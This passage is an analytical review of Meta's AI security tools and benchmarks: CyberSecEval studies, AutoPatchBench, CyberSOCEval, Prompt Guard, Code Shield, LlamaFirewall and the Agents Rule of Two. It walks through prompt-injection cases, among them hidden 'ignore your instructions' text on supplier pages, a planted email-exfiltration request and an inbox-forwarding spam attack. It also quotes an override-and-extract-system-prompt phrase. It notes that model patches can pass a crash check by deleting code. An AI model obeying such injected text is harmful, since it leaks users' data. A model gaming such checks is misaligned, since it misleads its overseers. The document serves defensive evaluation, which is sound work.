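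Google's Naptime project soon undercut that conclusion. Meta's researchers had given the models the program and asked for an answer, while Naptime gave models tools and let them work in several steps. *CyberSecEval 3* reports that Naptime scored up to 20 times higher on the same benchmark. The maximum score is 1, so a twentyfold gain is possible only from a starting score of 0.05 or less. Still, the same kinds of model went from almost complete failure to some success without any retraining. Later in 2024, Google's follow-up project, Big Sleep, found a previously unknown and exploitable memory flaw in widely used software. Lukošiūtė and Swanda cite this as the first public example of an AI agent finding such a flaw.

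Version 3, from July 2024, includes a study of whether a model makes human attackers more effective. Meta recruited 62 of its employees, 31 with offensive security experience and 31 technical staff without it. Each spent an hour trying to break into a practice computer with the help of a search engine, then an hour on a different computer with a search engine and Llama 3 405B. The researchers counted how many of four phases each person completed, from scanning the network to gaining full control.

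The novices completed 32 phases without the model and 39 with it, an increase of 22%. The experts completed 6% fewer with it. Neither difference was statistically significant. For the novices, the p-value was 0.34, meaning a gap at least this large would arise about a third of the time if the model had no effect. No novice completed all four phases, with or without the model.

The order of the two hours makes the result hard to interpret. Everyone worked without the model first, so the novices may have improved in the second hour because they had just practised. Sessions also ran late, so some participants may have been short of time by then, which would hide a benefit. The researchers varied which computer came first, but not whether people had the model first. Giving half of each group the model in the first hour would have helped separate its effect from those of practice and fatigue.

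The study was also small, and results varied so much between people that only a large effect would have stood out, as the paper acknowledges. At most, it makes a dramatic benefit unlikely for Meta employees who had an hour with a chatbot and an easy target. Llama 3 may still have given novices some help.

Version 3 tests phishing with simulated victims. The tested model tries to persuade another language model, which plays a person with a made-up job and interests, to do something unsafe, such as open a harmful attachment. A judge model scored 250 cases for each tested model, and four people rated a small sample on a scale from 1 to 5. They gave GPT-4 Turbo 2.90, Llama 3 405B 2.62 and Mixtral 8x22B 1.53. The judge's scores correlated strongly with the human ratings (r = 0.89), but real people may react differently from simulated victims.

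Lukošiūtė and Swanda suggest that phishing is limited by parts of the operation other than persuasive writing. They note that the FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable rise in phishing in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release, though they acknowledge that attackers may just have been slow to adopt the new tools.

Finally, Meta let four models attack a Windows server on their own, in 85 runs of up to 100 steps each. The appendix to *CyberSecEval 3* divides the runs among Llama 3.1 70B, Llama 3 405B, GPT-4 Turbo and Qwen2 72B, though the paper elsewhere gives the total as if it belonged to one model. The models were good at scouting the network but mostly failed after that. None completed any challenge that Meta had classed as high-risk.

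Meta concluded that attackers were unlikely to succeed with autonomous agents built on Llama 3, but it had used a simple set-up and warned that a better one might get better results. In 2026 models routinely work as agents that run tools and correct their own mistakes, which is close to how Naptime got better results. The low-risk findings of 2024, even if they were right about Llama 3 as Meta tested it, are therefore not evidence that a 2026 model is safe to release.

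### Skill at defending

Version 4 focuses on defence. Its AutoPatchBench test set, released in April 2025 (Meta, 2025), measures whether AI can repair security flaws found by fuzzing, a method that feeds a program huge numbers of semi-random inputs until one makes it crash. It contains 136 real flaws in C and C++ programs, each with a fix by a human developer. An easier subset, AutoPatchBench-Lite, has 113 flaws whose cause lies in a single function.

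The model receives the crash report and the relevant code, and writes a patch. The patched program must first build and no longer crash on the original input. A patch can pass this check without fixing the bug, for example by deleting the code that crashed. Patches that pass therefore go through ten more minutes of fuzzing, and then a comparison of the program's internal state with that of the version the human developer fixed.

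On the easier subset, models produced patches that passed the first check for about 60% of the flaws, but patches that passed every check for only 5% to 11%. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for instance, fell from 61.1% to 5.3%. Meta used a basic patching program that looked only at functions named in the crash report, so these figures understate what models could do.

Even the lower figures are too high. Security experts examined 44 patches by Llama 4 Maverick that had survived the extra fuzzing. Twelve also passed the comparison, but the experts accepted only five of those. If the 44 were all that survived fuzzing, the model correctly repaired 5 of 113 flaws, or about 4%. The comparison did not reject any patch that the experts considered correct, so it is useful for filtering out bad patches but cannot replace human review.

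Newer agents seem to write sounder patches. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, September 2026), another benchmark, found that checking only for the crash inflates the success rate by a factor of 1.83 on average. This implies that roughly half of the patches that stop the crash also pass stricter checks, compared with fewer than one in five in Meta's test. The two benchmarks use different flaws and checks, so the comparison is rough. Shen and colleagues also found that agents often reproduce the developer's own patch from memory. AutoPatchBench could have the same problem, since its flaws and their fixes come from a public dataset.

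The other part of version 4 is CyberSOCEval, the benchmark of security analysts' work that Meta built with CrowdStrike. It has two sets of multiple-choice questions (Deason, Bali and colleagues, *CyberSOCEval*, 2025). Llama models drafted most of the questions, and security experts checked and edited every one.

| Test | Material | Questions | Scores | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware analysis | Logs of malicious programs running in a closed environment | 609 | 23–34% | 0.6–4.3% |
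| Threat intelligence | 45 reports on attackers and their methods | 588 | 43–53% | 1.7–2.9% |

The scores look low partly because the marking is strict. A question can have several correct options, and a model gets credit only if it chooses all of them and nothing else. Models scored 5 to 10 percentage points higher on the threat reports when they received the text instead of images of the pages.

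Models that reason at length before answering did not have the large advantage they have in mathematics and coding. Deason and colleagues suspect that these models' training contained too little security work. They published the results in September 2025 and corrected the malware scores the next month, after Microsoft's researchers found a bug in the test's code. The tests predate the release of GPT-5 and Claude 4, so the scores are weak evidence of what the best models can do now.

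The multiple-choice format makes grading easy and repeatable, but an analyst has to decide what to investigate without a list of options. Deason and colleagues therefore warn against using the scores to predict how well a model would perform in a real security team. They also note that Llama models may have an advantage on questions written by other Llama models.

Outside researchers have used the benchmark, sometimes only in part. *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* (2025) reports results for threat intelligence but leaves out malware analysis because the logs were too long for the models. A full prompt can reach 128,000 tokens and a shortened one about 32,000, but the researchers had trained their models on sequences of at most 8,000. Shortening the logs did not significantly change the scores of the larger models that Deason and colleagues tested, so an even shorter version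 might make the test usable for small models that a security team could run on its own machines.

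## Prompt Guard, Code Shield and LlamaFirewall: protection for applications and agents

When Meta launched Purple Llama in December 2023, Simon Willison mainly objected that neither of the first CyberSecEval's subjects, insecure code and help with attacks, was "anywhere near as important as prompt injection mitigation". He suspected that Meta had said little about prompt injection because its researchers, like everyone else, did not yet know how to fix it.

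Meta has since released two generations of a prompt injection filter, and a system that supervises AI agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks). These releases answer the complaint that Meta was neglecting the problem. But the filters miss many attacks, and in October 2025 Meta called prompt injection unsolved.

### Prompt Guard and its three labels

Prompt Guard, released in July 2024, is a classifier with 86 million parameters, about 1% of the size of Llama Guard 3 8B. It labels each piece of text as "jailbreak" (explicitly malicious prompts), "injection" (documents and other outside data that contain instructions) or "benign" (everything else).

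Meta's *Prompt Guard 86M* gives an example of each kind of attack. The jailbreak is a demand to ignore previous instructions and reveal the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model). The injection is a polite request to recommend one product over all others. That request would be harmless if the pharmacy's own manager typed it, but on a supplier's web page it is an attempt to steer the chatbot. Developers therefore have to consider where a text came from before acting on the "injection" label.

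Prompt Guard can't do this for them because it classifies each text without the developer's instructions or the rest of the conversation. It flags text that would be suspicious in any application, such as a known jailbreaking technique, so one small model can serve many applications. But it can miss attacks that are only recognizable in context. For example, a request to read out an order breaches privacy if it comes from anyone other than the customer who placed it.

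Prompt Guard had a recall of 97.5% and a false positive rate of 3.9% on a jailbreak dataset that Meta had not used in training, according to *CyberSecEval 3*. To test it on injections hidden in other text, Meta reused its CyberSecEval tests and used similar texts without injections as the harmless cases. Prompt Guard caught 71.4% of the injections and wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless texts.

Because most documents contain no attack, even a 1% false positive rate can produce more false alarms than correct detections. Suppose the pharmacy's chatbot reads 10,000 documents, 10 of which contain injections. Prompt Guard would catch about 7 of the 10, miss about 3, and wrongly flag about 100 of the other 9,990. Only about one flagged document in 15 would contain an attack. The false alarms may not matter if the chatbot can skip a flagged web page and read another, but they matter more if the documents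 are customers' emails.

Meta recommended scanning all third-party documents anyway, because it considered indirect injection the largest realistic security risk for these applications. It let developers decide whether to filter users' own messages. It also advised them to train Prompt Guard further on their application's prompts before using it, which may be hard for small developers.

### Prompt Guard 2: a narrower target

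Meta released Prompt Guard 2 in April 2025 in two sizes, with 86 million and 22 million parameters. Both have only two labels, "benign" and "malicious". Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M*, the model card for both sizes, explains that the old "injection" label was meant to catch any text that might make a model follow instructions by accident, and that this was "too broad to be useful". The new models flag a text only if it contains an explicit attempt to override earlier instructions.

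This makes the classifier's job clearer but leaves out part of the problem Willison raised. The polite request to recommend a product, which Meta had used as an example of an injection a year earlier, seems to fall outside the new definition because it does not explicitly override anything.

Meta also enlarged the training data and added a penalty to the training objective for extreme certainty about harmless examples. Ordinary training rewards a classifier for becoming ever more certain about the harmless examples it has seen, which can make it unreliable on unfamiliar text. Meta then compared the models on a private set of English jailbreaks and harmless prompts, built from datasets not used in training.

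| Model | Parameters | Recall at a 1% false positive rate | Time per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 1 | 86 million | 21.2% | 92.4 ms |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger | 86 million | 97.5% | 92.4 ms |
| Prompt Guard 2, smaller | 22 million | 88.7% | 19.3 ms |

The first version's 21.2% is far below the 97.5% Meta reported for it in 2024. The new test allows fewer false alarms and uses different data, so the two figures don't contradict each other. But a developer who set the first version to raise few false alarms could have had much weaker protection than the 2024 figure suggested.

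The smaller model is mainly for English. Meta built it on Microsoft's DeBERTa-xsmall, which has no multilingual version, and the performance gap between the smaller and larger models is wider in other languages.

Both models accept at most 512 tokens at a time, so developers have to split longer documents and check each piece, which makes a false alarm more likely. A document of 5,000 tokens needs ten checks. If each check had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or nearly 10%. The real figure is probably lower because pieces of the same document resemble each other, but it would still be above 1% for most long documents.

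### Code Shield: scanning code as a model writes it

Code Shield runs CyberSecEval's Insecure Code Detector on code generated by a model before it reaches a user or a production system. The first stage looks for suspicious patterns and takes about 60 milliseconds, and about 90% of scans end there. If it finds any, a more thorough second stage runs, which takes about 300 milliseconds. Developers choose what happens to code that fails the scan.

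Suppose the pharmacy's model writes a program that looks up customers by email address and pastes whatever the visitor types directly into a database command. A visitor could type part of a command instead of an address and make the database return everyone's records. This attack is called SQL injection. A rule can catch the flaw because the pasting leaves a recognisable pattern in the code.

A program might look up an order by its number without checking that the order belongs to the person asking. Each line is ordinary and safe on its own, and pattern rules generally can't detect the missing check because they don't contain information about who is allowed to see what. Meta recommends using further analysis tools before shipping the code.

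CyberSecEval's insecure-code tests can't measure how much Code Shield helps, because both use the same detector. If Code Shield blocked everything the detector flags, the measured rate of insecure code would fall to zero, but the roughly one-fifth of insecure code that the detector misses would remain.

### LlamaFirewall: one task through three checks

An agent is riskier than a chatbot because it acts on what it reads. LlamaFirewall, which Meta released on 29 April 2025, runs several filters at different points in an agent's work. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) describes the tool as a final layer of defence and reports that Meta uses it in production.

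Suppose an employee of the pharmacy asks an agent to collect prices from three suppliers' websites and write a program to load them into the company's database. Prompt Guard 2 scans the request and each web page. The first supplier's page contains hidden text telling the agent to ignore its instructions, and Prompt Guard 2 blocks it.

The second supplier's page contains a routine-looking request for visitors to email their current stock list to a given address. The request doesn't try to override the agent's instructions, so Prompt Guard 2 lets it through, and the agent plans to send the email. AlignmentCheck, a large language model given instructions and a few worked examples, is meant to stop this by comparing the agent's reasoning and actions with the user's original request. The user didn't ask the agent to send a stock list, so AlignmentCheck flags the plan and LlamaFirewall halts it.

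Without the email, the agent then writes the program. Code Shield detects that the program pastes text from the web pages into a database command, and withholds it until the agent fixes it. The pharmacy can also add its own simple filters, such as one that blocks outgoing messages containing anything that looks like a prescription number.

AlignmentCheck is the most original of the three because it can catch an injection by its effect on the agent, even if the injected text looks harmless. Meta presents this as its main advantage over filters that inspect content. It is less suited to attacks that stay within the task. For example, if a supplier's page leads the agent to record a false price, the agent's actions still match the request to collect prices.

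Meta tested the system on *AgentDojo* (2024), a benchmark in which agents carry out simulated tasks while reading data that contains planted attacks. An attack succeeds if the agent does what the attacker wanted. The test covered ten agents, each built on a different language model, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Cybersecurity for Agents*. Learnopoly's *META AI OPEN-SOURCE LLAMAFIREWALL* gives the result for Prompt Guard 2 alone, and Vaughan's *LlamaFirewall and Codex CLI* (2026) gives the results for AlignmentCheck and the combination.

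| Defence | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| None | 17.6% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 7.5% |
| AlignmentCheck | 2.9% |
| Both | 1.75% |

Together, Prompt Guard 2 and AlignmentCheck stopped 90% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. AlignmentCheck alone stopped 84%, and Prompt Guard 2 alone stopped 57%. If their misses were unrelated, about 7% of these attacks would have got past both filters. About 10% did, which suggests that attacks that get past one filter are more likely than average to get past the other.

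A defence can block attacks by stopping the agent from doing anything, so the loss of useful work matters too. Prompt Guard 2 caused little loss at the setting in the table. At a stricter setting, which reduced the agents' useful work by 3%, it cut the attack success rate by 81.2%, to 3.3%. For the same loss of useful work, the best competing filter, made by ProtectAI, cut the rate by only 22.2%.

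How much useful work is lost with AlignmentCheck depends on the model that does the checking. On Meta's own data, Llama 4 Maverick caught 83.8% of attacks with a false positive rate of 2.5%, while Llama 3.3 70B caught 90.6% with a rate of 4.6%, according to a summary by the consultancy OwnYourAI. OwnYourAI describes the loss as minimal with Maverick, moderate with Llama 3.3 70B and severe with models of 8 billion parameters or fewer. If the pharmacy's agent did 1,000 harmless tasks a day and AlignmentCheck judged each once, a 2.5% false positive rate would mean 25 wrongly stopped tasks a day.

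A developer who wants AlignmentCheck therefore has to pay for a large model to watch the agent. Chennabasappa and colleagues also call AlignmentCheck "still experimental". The standard set-up on PyPI's *LlamaFirewall* page requires an account with Together, which hosts models. The agent's reasoning, and any customer data in it, would go to Together unless the developer changed the set-up.

The AgentDojo results are also weaker evidence than they look. *Indirect Prompt Injections*, a paper on a different pair of filters, reports that they allowed either no successful attacks or the lowest rate of them on each of four benchmarks, including AgentDojo. It also found flawed measures of success and software bugs in the benchmarks. If a simple defence can get a nearly perfect score, LlamaFirewall's 1.75% may reflect the benchmark's flaws as much as the strength of the defence.

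### Detection on unfamiliar data

Researchers outside Meta have found much lower detection rates for Prompt Guard 2 than Meta did. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) tested several detectors on about 105,000 texts from 18 public datasets. Prompt Guard 2 caught 48.5% of jailbreaks and 37.3% of indirect injections, and wrongly flagged 0.4% of harmless texts.

At these rates, a scan of the pharmacy's 10,000 documents would catch about 4 of the 10 injections and raise 40 false alarms. The first Prompt Guard, at its published rates, would raise more than twice as many false alarms but miss three injections instead of six.

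Fomin's test allowed fewer false alarms, which explains part of the gap with Meta's 97.5%. Different definitions of an attack probably contribute too. Public datasets include role-play jailbreaks, for example, while Prompt Guard 2 is not meant to flag text that never tries to override instructions. But a developer who wants general protection from injections needs to know how many get through, including those Meta didn't design the filter to catch.

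Fomin also shows why detectors can look better in development than in use. The usual method is to mix many datasets, train on one part and test on the rest. Fomin did this with a simple classifier that uses the internal activity of Llama 3.1 8B, and it gave a random attack a higher score than a random harmless text 99.6% of the time. When Fomin instead held out each dataset in turn from training and tested the classifier on it, the figure fell to 91.2%.

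One possible reason is that many datasets consist entirely of attacks or entirely of harmless texts. A classifier can then score well by learning to recognize a collection of office emails, for example, without learning what an attack is. Fomin does not claim to have proved this, since removing 14 such shortcuts barely changed the result. The experiment is also not direct evidence about Prompt Guard 2, and Meta did use separate datasets for its private test. Still, it suggests that developers should distrust any score from data that resembles the training data.

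Prompt Guard 2 still compares fairly well with other text filters. In Fomin's tests, ProtectAI's detector caught only 8% of indirect injections and raised more false alarms than Prompt Guard 2. Deepset's detector caught nearly every attack but also flagged 82.4% of harmless texts, too many to be useful. Fomin's own classifier caught 53.1% of indirect injections with a false positive rate of 3.7%, and it also caught more than Prompt Guard 2 at the same false positive rate. But it needs access to a model's internal activity. Fomin works for Zenity, a security company.

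Mozilla.ai's measurements, published on its documentation page *Prompt Guard*, vary even more between datasets. Prompt Guard 2 had 97% recall on Gandalf, a collection of attempts to extract a password from a model, but an F1 of only 0.24 on a dataset from Deepset. If every flag on the Deepset data was correct, that F1 would mean a recall of about 13%. A developer can't predict from either figure how well the filter will work on the pharmacy's documents, so it makes sense to follow Meta's advice and test it on them first.

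Attackers who adapt to a defence do even better. Willison (2025) reports in *New prompt injection papers* that researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere got past 12 published defences, most of them more than 90% of the time.

### The Agents Rule of Two

Even a low success rate is dangerous if an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1.75% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds would be 1 − 0.9825¹⁰⁰, or about 83%. Real attempts are not independent, but an attacker can easily send 100 emails.

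Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published on 31 October, is a design rule that does not depend on detecting the attack. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, it says, an agent should have no more than two of these three properties in one session:

- it processes untrustworthy inputs;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change things or communicate with the outside world.

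Meta's example is an email assistant with all three properties. A spam message contains instructions to gather the private contents of the inbox and forward them to the attacker. The attack fails if any one property is missing. If the assistant reads only messages from trusted senders, it never sees the instructions. If it has no access to private data, it has none to forward. If it needs a person's approval before emailing anyone new, it can't send the data to the attacker on its own.

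The pharmacy's purchasing agent breaks the rule if it can read suppliers' websites, see the company's stock records and send email. The simplest remedy is probably to have an employee approve each email. If the agent only has to collect prices, the pharmacy could remove its access to email and require approval for any change it makes to the database.

An agent that needs constant approval under these limits saves less work, and people may approve its requests without reading them. Meta acknowledges this weakness and says the rule supplements other security measures, such as giving an agent no more access than it needs. It also concedes that some useful agents will be hard to fit within the rule, such as those that run in the background with nobody to approve their actions.

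Willison welcomed the Rule of Two. He had previously warned of a "lethal trifecta" of private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate externally, but this covered only data theft. The new rule also covers agents that can do damage by changing things. He was pleased that another major lab had concluded that attempts to filter injections "have not proven reliable enough to depend on".

Posting as simonw in an online discussion of his article, he then objected that Meta's diagram marked the combination of untrustworthy inputs and the power to change things as "safe", although an agent with only those two properties can still do harm. He is right, because an agent with no access to private data could still be tricked into posting false health advice on the pharmacy's public page. The rule is best read as a minimum that prevents the worst outcomes, which is all Meta claims for it in the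 text.

Meta recommends LlamaFirewall, Prompt Guard, Code Shield and Llama Guard as complements to the rule. An agent may have all three properties if a person or "another reliable means of validation" supervises it, and Meta is researching whether LlamaFirewall could eventually provide that supervision. For now, Meta prefers conventional software controls and human approval. By its standard, the pharmacy should not rely on LlamaFirewall alone to supervise an agent with all three properties.
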